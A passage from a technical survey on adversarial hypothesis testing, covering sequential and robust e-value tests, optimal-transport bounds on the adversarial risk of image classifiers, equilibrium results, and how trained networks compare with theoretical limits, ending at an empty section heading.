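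A similar theorem covers tests whose two error probabilities must shrink at the same rate. The best exponent is the smallest Chernoff information between the two sets, again whether or not the adversary watches. Suppose the chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.4 under the null and between 0.6 and 0.8 under the alternative, and the adversary may choose a new coin before every toss. The closest pair is 0.4 and 0.6, and the best test is a majority vote. In the proof, the gambler's multiplier is now the square root of the likelihood ratio, which is 0.816 for heads and 1.225 for tails. Under the alternative, its average is 0.980 if the chance of heads is 0.6 and lower for the other permitted coins, so the expected fortune after n tosses is at most 0.980^n. A missed detection requires a fortune of at least 1, so its probability is also at most 0.980^n. The exponent is −log₂ 0.980, or about 0.029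 bits.

Brandão and colleagues developed these theorems for a quantum problem. Two parties share many pairs of particles and want to know whether the pairs are in a particular entangled state or in a separable one, with no entanglement between the parties. Even in a separable state, the particles that one party holds may be entangled with one another, so successive outcomes need not be independent. But if the parties can only measure their own particles and exchange ordinary messages, measuring some pairs leaves the others in a separable state. Each new outcome therefore follows one of the permitted distributions, and earlier outcomes may influence which one. An adaptive adversary could produce the same dependence, so the classical theorem gives the exponent for the quantum test, though computing it may require measurements on ever larger blocks of pairs. Without limits on the measurements,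 the simple formula can fail. Bergh, Datta and Salzmann (2023), in *Composite Classical and Quantum Channel Discrimination*, cite cases in which testing two convex sets of quantum states is strictly harder than testing the worst single pair of states, one from each set.

### When the analyst decides when to stop

The tests so far use a fixed number of observations. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) lets the analyst stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while the adversary still watches the data and adapts.

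The test keeps two running totals because the closest pair of distributions can depend on the direction in which we measure relative entropy. Suppose the scores 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely under the null P, and the alternative contains every distribution Q with a mean of at least 1.6. D(P||Q) is smallest, at 0.465 bits, when Q gives the scores probabilities of 0.107, 0.186 and 0.707. D(Q||P) is smallest, at 0.421 bits, when those probabilities are 0.082, 0.236 and 0.682.

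Let D₀ be the smallest D(P||Q) between the two sets and D₁ the smallest D(Q||P). The analyst keeps two running totals, one of the evidence for the null, using the pair that attains D₀, and one of the evidence for the alternative, using the pair that attains D₁. The analyst accepts the null when the first total reaches A bits and rejects it when the second reaches B bits.

The betting argument shows that, whatever the adversary does, the probability of a missed detection is at most 2^(−A) and the probability of a false alarm is at most 2^(−B). The Pythagorean inequality implies that, under the null, the first total rises by at least D₀ bits per observation on average, so the expected length of the test is at most about A/D₀. Under the alternative, the same inequality implies an expected length of at most about B/D₁.

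Modak and colleagues divide the bits of protection against each error by the longest expected test under the hypothesis where that error can occur. The exponent for false alarms is then E₀ = B·D₀/A, and the exponent for missed detections is E₁ = A·D₁/B. Their product is D₀·D₁ for any choice of A and B. They prove that no test does better, so the achievable pairs of exponents are exactly those with

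E₀·E₁ ≤ D₀·D₁.

With this definition, the analyst can make either exponent as large as they like. Doubling B squares the bound on false alarms without making the test longer under the null, so E₀ doubles. But the test takes twice as long under the alternative, so E₁ halves. Modak and colleagues also study a stricter requirement, that the test almost always finish within n observations under both hypotheses. The exponents per n observations can then be at most D₁ for false alarms and D₀ for missed detections, and both can reach these limits at once.

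A test of fixed length can't do this. In the example with coins from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, D₀ and D₁ are both

0.4·log₂(0.4/0.6) + 0.6·log₂(0.6/0.4) = 0.117 bits.

A majority vote has an error exponent of 0.029 bits for both false alarms and missed detections. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 55% heads increases the false alarm exponent to 0.066 but reduces the missed detection exponent to 0.007. The sequential test reaches 0.117 for both, about four times as much as the majority vote.

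In this example, the sequential test stops when either heads or tails leads by some number k. The probability of error is at most 1/(1 + 1.5^k), so k = 35 keeps both error probabilities below one in a million. Even against the worst adversary, the test takes at most 175 tosses on average, whereas a majority vote needs about 550 for the same error rates. The sequential test is shorter on average because it uses extra tosses only when the sample looks ambiguous, while a fixed-length test must always be long enough for those rare samples. The standard deviation of its length is about 65 tosses in the worst case. If the chance of heads is always 0.2, the sequential test takes only 58 tosses on average.

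### Betting against a corrupted null

Modak and colleagues' analyst still has to choose both thresholds in advance and stick to them. In practice, an analyst may want to look at the results, collect more data, and stop for unplanned reasons. But an analyst who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every observation will eventually reject almost any true null.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data, with expected value at most 1 under every distribution in the null. It is the payoff of a 1-unit bet against the null at fair or worse odds. If the analyst starts with 1 unit and keeps reinvesting the whole fortune in such bets, the fortune is a test supermartingale, meaning a non-negative supermartingale under the null that starts at 1. A large fortune is evidence against the null, because the bets would not be expected to make money if the null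 were true. By Ville's inequality, the analyst can look as often as desired and reject at level α once the fortune reaches 1/α. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that when each bet pays an ordinary likelihood ratio, this is Wald's sequential test without the boundary for accepting the null.

Saha and Ramdas combine such bets with Huber's clipping. The null may be a whole set of distributions even before any corruption. At each step, the adversary looks at the past and may move the next observation's distribution by up to ε in total variation distance from some member of that set. Clipping the likelihood ratio to the range from a to b limits what one false reading can do to the fortune, but the clipped ratio s(x) may still average more than 1 under some corrupted null. Saha and Ramdas therefore divide it by a constant:

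e(x) = s(x)/(M + (b − a)ε).

M is the largest average of s(x) under any uncorrupted null. Moving a distribution by ε in total variation distance can raise the average of s(x) by at most (b − a)ε, so e(x) averages at most 1 whatever the adversary does. The same argument applies at every step, given the past, so the false alarm guarantee holds against an adaptive adversary. The argument doesn't require the dominance property used in Huber's proof.

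The analyst also needs a single distribution to represent the null in the likelihood ratio. Saha and Ramdas use the reverse information projection, which in simple cases is the null distribution P with the smallest D(Q||P), where Q is the alternative. Suppose the null contains all coins with heads probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the alternative is a coin with heads probability 0.6, and ε = 0.05. The 0.4 coin represents the null. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 for heads and 0.667 for tails, and Huber's formula clips these to 1.326 and 0.754. M is 0.983, and the correction adds 0.029, so the bet pays 1.311 for heads and 0.746 for tails. If the adversary raises the chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.45, the average payoff is exactly 1.

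If the analyst doesn't know the alternative, Saha and Ramdas estimate it from the earlier data before each new bet, using an estimator that resists outliers, such as the median. Under the null, the bet is still fair or unfavorable to the analyst, who fixes it before seeing the next observation. When the estimate is too close to the null for the clipping levels to make sense, the analyst doesn't bet in that round. A poor estimate can slow the test but can't cause extra false alarms.

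### The price in power

Saha and Ramdas tested the method on simulated normal data with variance 1. The mean was 0 under the null and 1 under the alternative, and the false readings came from a very wide Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. With 1% contamination under the null, the robust fortunes did not grow, while those of the ordinary tests fluctuated wildly. Under the alternative, the robust fortunes grew exponentially, and faster when ε was smaller. They were nearly the same whether the alternative was known or estimated from the data. The results were similar when the null allowed any mean from −0.5 to 0.5.

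These are averages of only ten runs, and the contamination was random noise that did not react to the data, so only the proof covers an adversary who does react.

Protection against the adversary makes the fortune grow more slowly. For a known alternative with mean 1, we can calculate the slowdown directly. The table shows the average number of bits that the logarithm of the fortune gains per reading, first when all the data are honest and then under the worst corruption that ε allows. The last column shows the approximate number of honest readings needed to reject when α is 0.001.

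| ε | Growth, honest data | Growth, worst corruption | Honest readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 37 |

Protecting against 1% corruption takes about two extra readings. At 10%, the analyst needs more than 100 readings under the worst corruption. Most of this slowdown is unavoidable. When a least favourable pair exists, its likelihood ratio gives the fastest guaranteed growth, according to earlier work that *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* describes. At 10% corruption, that rate is 0.11 bits, only slightly more than the 0.09 in the table.

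Saha and Ramdas prove a general lower bound for their growth rate, but it is much looser. It guarantees 0.38 bits at 1% and nothing at 10%. They also show that the rate approaches that of the best non-robust test as ε goes to zero.

Their growth analysis assumes that under the alternative the corrupted distribution stays the same over time. This assumption is unnecessary if the analyst knows the alternative, because the same bet has at least the worst-case average growth at every step, even against an adversary who adapts. If the analyst is learning the alternative, an adversary could let the estimate settle and then change tactics. The growth rates would then no longer hold, though the false alarm guarantee still would.

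*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not cover bursts, because the limit on corruption applies to each step separately. In the normal example with ε = 1%, one reading can multiply the fortune by at most 4.8. Five false readings in a row at the start can multiply it by about 2,600, which is enough for a false alarm when α is one in a thousand, even though they make up only 1% of a sample of 500. In Saha and Ramdas's model, the adversary can replace each reading only with probability 1%, so it would get five in a row about once in 10 billion attempts. An intruder who can choose which readings to replace does not have this restriction.

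The analyst must also fix ε in advance. If the adversary may corrupt coin tosses to any extent, every coin belongs to the null hypothesis, and a test that keeps the probability of a false alarm below α can never detect anything with probability above α.

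## How do adversarial inputs to a classifier fit the same game?

A classifier usually takes one input at a time, such as a photograph, and assigns it to a class. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small for a person to notice can make a well-trained neural network mislabel a picture. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered in this way. The adversary resembles the forger who retouches a whole photograph.

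A classifier with two classes is a hypothesis test on a single observation. The observation x is the entire input, such as a list of pixel values. P is the distribution of inputs from the first class, which we take as the null, and Q is the distribution from the second. The analyst chooses a region A and assigns x to the second class if it falls in A. If the classes are equally common, the error rate on inputs that no adversary has altered is ½P(A) + ½Q(Aᶜ), where Aᶜ is everything outside A.

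The adversary knows A, sees the input and its true class, and may move the input by a distance of at most r, the perturbation radius. An input from the first class leads to an error if any point of A lies within r of it. Let A^r be the set of all points within r of A, which is A with a margin of width r added. The adversarial risk of the classifier is then

½P(A^r) + ½Q((Aᶜ)^r).

In the normal example with the cut-off at 0, A contains the readings above 0. If r is 0.5, A^r contains the readings above −0.5, and a reading from the null lands there 30.9% of the time.

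This definition counts an error whenever the altered input gets a different label from the original, even if the change has altered the true label. A perfect classifier can therefore have a positive adversarial risk, and the best achievable risk is zero only if the two classes are at least about 2r apart. Some researchers instead compare the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered input, which gives a perfect classifier a risk of zero. Pydi and Jog (2022) compare these and other definitions in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* and use the first, which suits changes that should be too small to affect the true label.

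### From moved inputs to moved distributions

Moving inputs one by one is equivalent to choosing a distribution from an uncertainty set defined by the Wasserstein-infinity distance W∞(P, P′). This is the smallest distance δ for which some transport plan turns P into P′ without moving any probability farther than δ. The Wasserstein distance in the sets built around training samples limits only the average move, so the adversary could move a few inputs much farther by leaving others alone.

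An adversary with a limit on the average movement can be much stronger than one with the same limit on each input. Suppose inputs from the first class are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inputs from the second are always 0. The average distance between the classes is 0.5, so an adversary with an average limit of 0.3 can make them identical by moving each class half the way, and the analyst can only guess. If no single input may move by more than 0.3, the analyst can assign everything above 0.3 to the first class. Inputs from the second class never get past 0.3, and inputs from the first stay above it if they start above 0.6, so the error rate is 30%. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) uses these two classes to make the same point with a limit of 0.75, but at that limit the two adversaries are equally strong, since either can move every input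 to 0.5.

For a fixed region A, the highest probability that any distribution within W∞ distance r of P gives to A is exactly P(A^r). It cannot be higher, because whatever ends up in A must have started within r of it. The adversary reaches this value by moving every input in A^r to a point of A. The same argument works for Q and Aᶜ. Since the adversary chooses the two distributions separately, the adversarial risk is equal to

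max [½P′(A) + ½Q′(Aᶜ)], over all P′ and Q′ with W∞(P, P′) ≤ r and W∞(Q, Q′) ≤ r.

This is the worst-case error of an ordinary robust test. The equality is difficult to prove in general because A^r can be so irregular that its probability is undefined in the usual framework, even when the probability of A is defined. Pydi and Jog solve this by extending the distributions to a larger family of sets.

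They then connect these sets to the theorem of Huber and Strassen, which guarantees a least favourable pair if the function v(A) = P(A^r) is 2-alternating and the uncertainty set contains every distribution that stays within v. The proof of the first condition takes two steps. A point is within r of A ∪ B exactly when it is within r of A or within r of B, so (A ∪ B)^r is the union of A^r and B^r. A point within r of A ∩ B is within r of both, so (A ∩ B)^r lies inside the overlap of A^r and B^r. It follows that

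v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ P(A^r ∪ B^r) + P(A^r ∩ B^r) = v(A) + v(B).

The two sides differ when, for example, A and B are separate but less than 2r apart. Inputs between them can reach either one, so the right side counts those inputs twice and the left side once.

The second condition also holds, because W∞(P, P′) is at most r exactly when P′(A) ≤ P(A^r) for every A. So a least favourable pair exists for inputs that are lists of numbers, and the same pair is worst at every threshold. By the coupling argument for Huber's test, this pair is also worst when the analyst gets several independent inputs and the adversary may move each by up to r.

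### The error that no classifier can avoid

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are at most 2r apart. The adversary can move both to the point halfway between them. Any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two pictures. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use this to derive a lower bound on the error of every possible classifier against such an adversary.

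Pair each input from the first class with one from the second, using any transport plan between P and Q. If the two inputs in a pair are at most 2r apart, the classifier gets at most one of them right under attack. It may get both right if they are farther apart. The adversarial risk is therefore at least half the share of pairs that are at most 2r apart. The best bound comes from the plan that makes this share as large as possible. Write D_r(P, Q) for the smallest share of pairs that any plan leaves more than 2r apart. Then every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least

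½(1 − D_r(P, Q)).

D_r is an optimal transport cost in which moving a point by up to 2r has cost 0 and moving it farther has cost 1. At r = 0, D_r is the total variation distance, and the formula gives the lowest error rate possible without an adversary.

Some classifier comes as close to this bound as we like. By a theorem that Volker Strassen proved in 1965, D_r(P, Q) is the largest value of Q(C) − P(C^(2r)) over all regions C, or the limit of such values. If a region C attains this value, the classifier can assign everything within r of C to the second class. The adversary cannot move a second-class input that starts in C out of this larger region, so the probability of error for the second class is at most 1 − Q(C). The adversary can move a first-class input into the larger region only if the input starts within 2r of C, which has probability P(C^(2r)). The average of the two errors is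 then at most ½(1 − D_r(P, Q)), which matches the lower bound.

With finitely many inputs, finding the fewest mistakes a classifier can make against the adversary is a matching problem. A line joins each cat picture to every dog picture within 2r of it, and the answer is the largest number of lines that have no picture in common. If there are ten pictures of each animal and that number is four, every classifier makes at least four mistakes on the twenty pictures, and some classifier makes exactly four. The same calculation gives bounds for real image datasets.

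The adversary can make the two classes indistinguishable when W∞(P, Q) ≤ 2r. This resembles the condition for edits under both hypotheses, where the two distortion budgets had to add up to at least the earth mover distance between the sources. Pydi and Jog also derive a simpler bound from ordinary Wasserstein distances but warn that it is often too loose to be useful. In the normal example with r = 1, this bound is zero, although the true lowest risk is 50%.

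The derivation assumes that any two inputs have a point halfway between them, which is true for lists of numbers but not for every kind of data. For example, if inputs are categories and any two different categories are 1 apart, an adversary with r = 0.5 can't change any input, yet all inputs are within 2r of one another. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this problem by counting two inputs as indistinguishable only if the adversary can turn both into the same third input.

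### The normal example with moved inputs

In the normal example, the adversary adds r to every reading from the null and subtracts r from every reading from the alternative. The means move from −1 and +1 to −(1 − r) and 1 − r, and the variance stays the same. The cut-off at 0 is still the best test, with an error probability of 1 − Φ(1 − r).

| Perturbation radius r | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
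| 0 | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% |
| 0.75 | 40.1% |
| 1 | 50% |

When r is greater than 1, the analyst does better by ignoring the reading. At r = 1.5, the cut-off at 0 has an error rate of 69%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

Pydi and Jog prove that these values are optimal by finding a transport plan that attains the bound. For r = 0.5, paired inputs may be up to 1 apart. Shifting the null distribution up by 1 gives a normal distribution with mean 0, which overlaps the alternative by 61.7%. That share of null readings can therefore be paired with alternative readings exactly 1 higher, and half of it is 30.9%. Shifting every null reading up by 2 would match the two distributions perfectly, but each pair would be 2 apart, which exceeds the limit.

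This adversary can change every reading but only slightly, whereas Huber's can give a few readings any value. The log-likelihood ratio for the worst pair is 2(1 − r)x and is not clipped. At r = 0.5, a reading of 50 adds 50 to the total, half as much as it would without an adversary. Trusting extreme readings is reasonable here because the adversary can produce a reading of 50 only from an honest one of at least 49.5.

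With 20 readings and r = 0.5, the worst-case error against shifts is 1.3% for the unclipped test and about 1.4% for Huber's test for 5% contamination. But the unclipped test does not protect against Huber's adversary.

The best cut-off stays at 0 only because this example is symmetric. If the null is three times as common as the alternative, the analyst should require a likelihood ratio above 3, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.55 without an adversary. At r = 0.5 each reading is weaker evidence, so the cut-off rises to 1.10. The lowest error rate increases from 12.7% to 22.3%, compared with 25% for always accepting the null.

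The boundary also moves when the classes differ in spread. Pydi and Jog work out the best classifier for two normal distributions with any means and variances. Suppose both means are 0, and the standard deviation is 1 under the null and 2 under the alternative. On unaltered data, the analyst should choose the alternative when a reading is more than 1.36 from zero, which gives an error rate of 34%. If the adversary may move readings by 0.5, this rule has an error rate of 52%, worse than guessing. The best cut-off under attack is 2.35, which lowers that error rate to 46% but raises the error rate on unaltered data to 39%.

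### Tests for inputs with many measurements

An adversary has more opportunities when an input has many measurements, because small changes to each can add up. Suppose an input consists of 101 independent normal measurements with variance 1. One is strong, with a mean of −1 under the null and +1 under the alternative. The other 100 are weak, with means of −0.2 and +0.2. The ordinary likelihood ratio test multiplies each measurement by its mean under the alternative and adds up the results. Its error rate on unaltered inputs is only 1.3%, mostly because of the weak measurements.

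Now let the adversary change every measurement by up to 0.2. That is enough to give all the weak measurements a mean of zero under both hypotheses, while the strong one keeps means of −0.8 and +0.8. Bhagoji and colleagues solve this problem for two normal distributions with the same covariance and for a wide range of limits on the adversary. Let μ be the list of means under the alternative, with the opposite values under the null. The adversary splits μ into two parts,

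μ = z + y,

where z is a change that the limit allows and y is what remains. The best z leaves the smallest possible remainder, measured relative to the noise. If the length of that remainder is α, the lowest possible error rate is 1 − Φ(α). With independent measurements of variance 1, the minimax test weights each measurement by its value in y. In this example y is 0.8 for the strong measurement and 0 for the rest, so the test uses only the strong measurement, with a worst-case error rate of 21%.

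The minimax test is less accurate than the ordinary test on honest inputs, where it is wrong 16% of the time. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the best classifier depends on the adversary's limit, so no classifier is best both with and without an attack. In this example, the analyst has to decide whether protection against changes of 0.2 is worth twelve times as many mistakes on honest inputs. If the limit is 0.3, the ordinary test is wrong 72% of the time under attack, and the minimax test 24%.

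Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani propose a generalised likelihood ratio test instead. The analyst treats the change as an unknown quantity and, for each hypothesis, estimates the permitted change that would best explain the input. The test then chooses the hypothesis with the better explanation. For independent normal measurements with equal variance, this means comparing

Σ max(|xᵢ − μᵢ| − r, 0)² and Σ max(|xᵢ + μᵢ| − r, 0)².

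The first sum measures how badly the alternative fits after the best correction, and the second does the same for the null. The test picks the hypothesis with the smaller sum. Tondi and colleagues' test for edited sequences also tries to undo the attack this way. With a single measurement and r below 1, the generalised test is the same as the cut-off at 0. With 101 measurements, it differs from both other tests, as the approximate error rates show.

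| Test | Honest inputs | Worst changes of up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 1.3% | 36% |
| Minimax | 16% | 21% |
| Generalised likelihood ratio | 1.4% | 36% |

The generalised test gives almost no protection here. The noise in each measurement is five times the largest change, so correcting for the change makes little difference. If the noise were much smaller than r, an altered weak measurement would fit both hypotheses almost perfectly after correction, and the test would rely on the strong measurements, as the minimax test does. The generalised test also extends easily to more than two classes, where a least favourable choice of distributions is rarely available. The analyst picks the class with the best corrected fit.

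These tests assume that the adversary knows the true class. Jin and Lai, who solved a minimax version of the problem for finite samples, also consider an adversary who does not. In the normal example with r = 0.5 and the cut-off at 0, this adversary's best strategy is to push every reading within 0.5 of zero across the cut-off. This makes many correct decisions wrong but also corrects some wrong ones. The error rate rises from 15.9% to 21.7%, compared with 30.9% if the adversary knows the class.

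### Is there an equilibrium?

Pydi and Jog proved that when the inputs are lists of numbers, this game has a pure equilibrium, in which the analyst uses one fixed classifier and the adversary one fixed attack. Their adversary may move an input anywhere within r without penalty. According to them, Pinot and colleagues had proved in 2020 that the game has no pure equilibrium. Both results can be true because Pinot and colleagues replace the hard limit r with a penalty.

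The normal example shows why a penalty matters. At the saddle point for r = 0.5, the adversary shifts every reading, even when the shift doesn't change the decision, as when a null reading moves from −3 to −2.5. If the adversary moved only the readings that could cross the cut-off, the analyst would notice the pattern.

Suppose we keep the limit of 0.5 but add a small penalty for each move. If the cut-off is 0, the adversary now moves only null readings between −0.5 and 0 and alternative readings between 0 and 0.5, each to just across the cut-off. After the attack, every reading between 0 and 0.5 comes from the null, and every reading between −0.5 and 0 comes from the alternative. An analyst who knew this would swap the two labels between −0.5 and 0.5 and have an error rate of 6.7%, less than half the rate without an adversary. The adversary would then change the attack, so these strategies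 are not an equilibrium. The penalties in Yasodharan and Loiseau's game could also force the players to randomise.

Pydi and Jog's result also assumes that the analyst may choose any region A. For spaces other than lists of numbers, they prove that the order of play makes no difference as long as any two points have a midpoint. For these spaces they guarantee only an approximate pure equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by switching.

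Real classifiers usually come from a limited family, such as neural networks with a given architecture, so the best region may not be available. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows how randomisation can then help. In its example, an input from the first class is always 0, and an input from the second is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The adversary can move inputs by up to 1. The analyst has two classifiers, one that assigns inputs below −0.5 to the second class and another that assigns inputs above 0.5 to it. Each has an error rate of 25% on unaltered inputs and 100% under attack. If the analyst tosses a coin to choose between them, the adversary has to guess which way to move an input from 0, and the error rate under attack falls to 75%. At equilibrium, the adversary also tosses a coin to choose the direction.

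The example is weaker evidence for randomising than it seems. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error rate of 50%, with or without an attack, and the transport bound shows that no classifier can do better here. The coin toss helps only because the analyst's options don't include a better classifier.

Meunier and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses that meet a mild continuity condition, the two orders of play give the same value once the analyst can randomise over a family of classifiers. An approximate equilibrium then always exists, and an exact one exists if the family is finite. In their experiments on neural networks that classify small colour photographs, training a mixture of networks improved accuracy under attack by more than one percentage point over the standard method with one network. But training two networks took about four times as long as training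 one, and training four took twelve times as long. Because the experiments required so much computation, Meunier and colleagues were reluctant to draw firm conclusions.

The analyst may not need to randomise if the permitted classifiers form a convex family, meaning that any average of two permitted classifiers is also permitted, as with linear classifiers. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Adversarial Example Games* that the order of play does not matter if the loss is convex too. When each measurement has its own limit, the best attack on linear classifiers typically shifts the means of the two classes towards each other, as in the normal example. But counting mistakes is not a convex loss, and Meunier and colleagues cite proofs that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for it in the adversarial setting. This limits what we can infer about error rates from the result on order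 of play.

### Does the theory cover the losses used in training?

Minimising the number of mistakes directly is computationally intractable in general, so training programs minimise an easier surrogate loss. The classifier computes a score f(x) and chooses the second class when the score is positive. One surrogate is the exponential loss, which is e^(−f(x)) for an input from the second class and e^(f(x)) for one from the first. Under attack, the loss for an input is the highest value the adversary can cause by moving that input by up to r.

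*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that the order of play still makes no difference for a very general class of surrogate losses, and that both players have optimal strategies. The scores may be any function of the input and may be infinite. The paper also shows that one worst-case pair of distributions works for every loss in the class. We would expect this of a least favourable pair in Huber and Strassen's sense, since it minimises a whole family of f-divergences at once.

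In the normal example, the best score for the exponential loss is (1 − r)x, which is half the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the worst pair. The average loss is e^(−(1 − r)²/2), which is 0.61 without an adversary and 0.88 at r = 0.5. At r = 1 the two distributions in the worst pair coincide, so the best score is zero for every input and the average loss is 1.

Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that their result helps explain transfer attacks, in which an adversarial input made for one neural network also fools another. Each optimal attack in their theory works against every optimal score function, so it depends on the data and not on a particular network. The argument is plausible for networks that come close to the lowest adversarial risk, but many networks in use may not. Computing these optimal attacks was still an open problem when they wrote.

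A minimax theorem for a surrogate loss also doesn't guarantee that training will reduce mistakes. Frank and Niles-Weed cite work by Meunier and colleagues showing that some commonly used surrogates are not adversarially consistent, meaning that a classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate loss without coming close to the lowest error rate. This can happen in the normal example with r = 1 if the score is always extremely close to zero but switches between positive and negative over distances much shorter than r. The average loss is then almost exactly 1, the lowest possible value. But the adversary can move any input to either a positive or a negative score and so cause an error every time, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong only half the time.

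## How close do working detectors come to the theoretical limits?

The matching calculation gives the fewest mistakes that any classifier can make on a given set of images when an adversary may move each image by up to r. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues compared this minimum with the number of mistakes trained networks made. They took two classes, with 2,000 training images per class, from each of three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They measured a change by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

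The networks had undergone adversarial training, in which a program attacks the network throughout training and adds the altered images to the training data. They classified at least 97% of unaltered images correctly. Under attack they made more mistakes than the theoretical minimum, and the gap widened as r grew. Beyond r = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, the training no longer worked at all. The true gaps may be larger, because an attack program doesn't always find the most harmful change.

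### More classes and newer models

With more than two classes, matching images in pairs is no longer enough. Suppose there is one picture each of a cat, a dog and a horse, all equally likely, and the adversary can make any two of them look the same. If the adversary can also turn all three into the same picture, the classifier has to guess among three animals and is wrong two thirds of the time. If it cannot, each altered picture could have come from only two animals, and a classifier that guesses between them is wrong half the time.

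Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, turn this into a linear program. Let p_v be the probability of image v and q_v the chance that the classifier gets it right under attack. The program is

maximise Σ p_v·q_v, with no q_v negative,

subject to Σ q_v ≤ 1 over every group of images from different classes that the adversary can turn into the same picture.

The lowest possible error rate is 1 minus the maximum. A large collection has too many groups to list, but leaving out the larger ones only removes constraints, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Leaving them out seems to weaken the bound little. On CIFAR-10 with r = 3, adding 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four did not change it.

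The gap between this bound and the error rates of trained networks was wider than with two classes. On three classes of CIFAR-10, adversarial training could not bring the error rate much below 60% at a radius where the minimum was close to zero. Random guessing would give an error rate of 67%. Larger networks helped slightly, and only at small radii.

Work on the bounds has continued, but without new comparisons of this kind. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extend them to the cross-entropy loss, which most training programs minimise as a stand-in for mistakes. The older bounds on mistakes also hold for this loss but are looser. They tested the method on 200 MNIST images from four classes and did not compare the results with trained models. Even at this size, their solver could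 not finish some of the cross-entropy calculations for large changes to the images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines 186 robust models from a public catalogue whose entries run to 2024. Of the 98 that defend CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, the best classifies 75.28% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so such a change has a length of at most 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. In 2023, Dai and colleagues found a minimum of zero for changes of length up to 2.0, so the minimum must be zero here too.

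| Images | Largest change | Lowest possible error, training images | Error of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | length 1.52 | 0 | 27% |
| MNIST | length 2.0 | 0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 2.0 | 0 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 0 | 24.7% |

The first four rows, from Dai and colleagues, describe certified models, which come with proofs for individual images that no permitted change alters the answer. An image without a proof counts as an error, so the actual error rates may be lower. The last row, from Bunzel, describes a model under attack, so a stronger attack could raise the figure.

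### What does a bound on a sample prove?

A minimum of zero means that some classifier makes no mistakes on these images. It can do this by giving every point within r of a training image that image's label, but it may still do badly on new images.

In the normal example, a minimum of zero on a sample is misleading. Two samples of continuous readings almost never contain exactly the same number, so the minimum at r = 0 is almost always zero, even though every classifier is wrong on at least 15.9% of new readings.

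The problem gets worse with more measurements. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent normal measurements with variance 1, and the two classes have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. But among 2,000 inputs from each class, the closest pair is about 73 apart, so the minimum on the sample stays at zero until r reaches about 36.

The minimum error on a sample underestimates the population minimum on average, whatever the data. This is because the best classifier for the population has the same expected error on a sample as on the population, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample. A clearly positive minimum on a large sample is therefore good evidence that the adversary can also force errors on new images, but a minimum of zero is only weak evidence that it can't. Human vision is better evidence that robust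 image classification is possible, since people usually recognize the altered pictures easily.

More data may not remove this bias quickly. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study a version of the game in which the adversary faces a penalty that rises smoothly with distance. They prove that, under certain conditions, the minimum on n inputs varies around its average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. That average may differ from the true minimum. They also bound how much worse the best classifier for the sample does on the population. For inputs with d ≥ 3 measurements, this bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). With d = 3,072, halving the bound would take 2^3072 times as much data. The bound shrinks faster if the data effectively have fewer dimensions, as images probably do.

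They avoid a hard limit r on how far the adversary can move an input, because with such a limit a tiny change in the inputs can make the minimum error rate jump. In their example, three equally likely inputs from different classes are just close enough for the adversary to move all of them to one point, so the minimum error rate is 2/3. If one input is even slightly farther away, the adversary can confuse only the other two, and the rate drops to 1/3.

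Trained networks fall short of the bound in two ways. At large radii, they fail even on the images they were trained on. At smaller radii, they can fit those images. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) cites a finding that adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images. In that case, the errors on new images come from poor generalisation, which a bound computed on the training images does not measure.

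A shortage of data may explain part of that failure, because a training set large enough for ordinary classification can be far too small for classification under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the lowest error that any learning method can reach when the two classes are normal with opposite but unknown means. Suppose there are 1,000 measurements with variance 1, and the means vary around zero with standard deviation 0.2. After 25 training examples, the best method is wrong on about 5 unaltered inputs in a million. If the adversary may change every measurement by 0.2, it is wrong about 15% of the time. The error rate under attack falls to 1.4% after 250 examples and to 0.7% with unlimited data.

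### Detecting altered inputs

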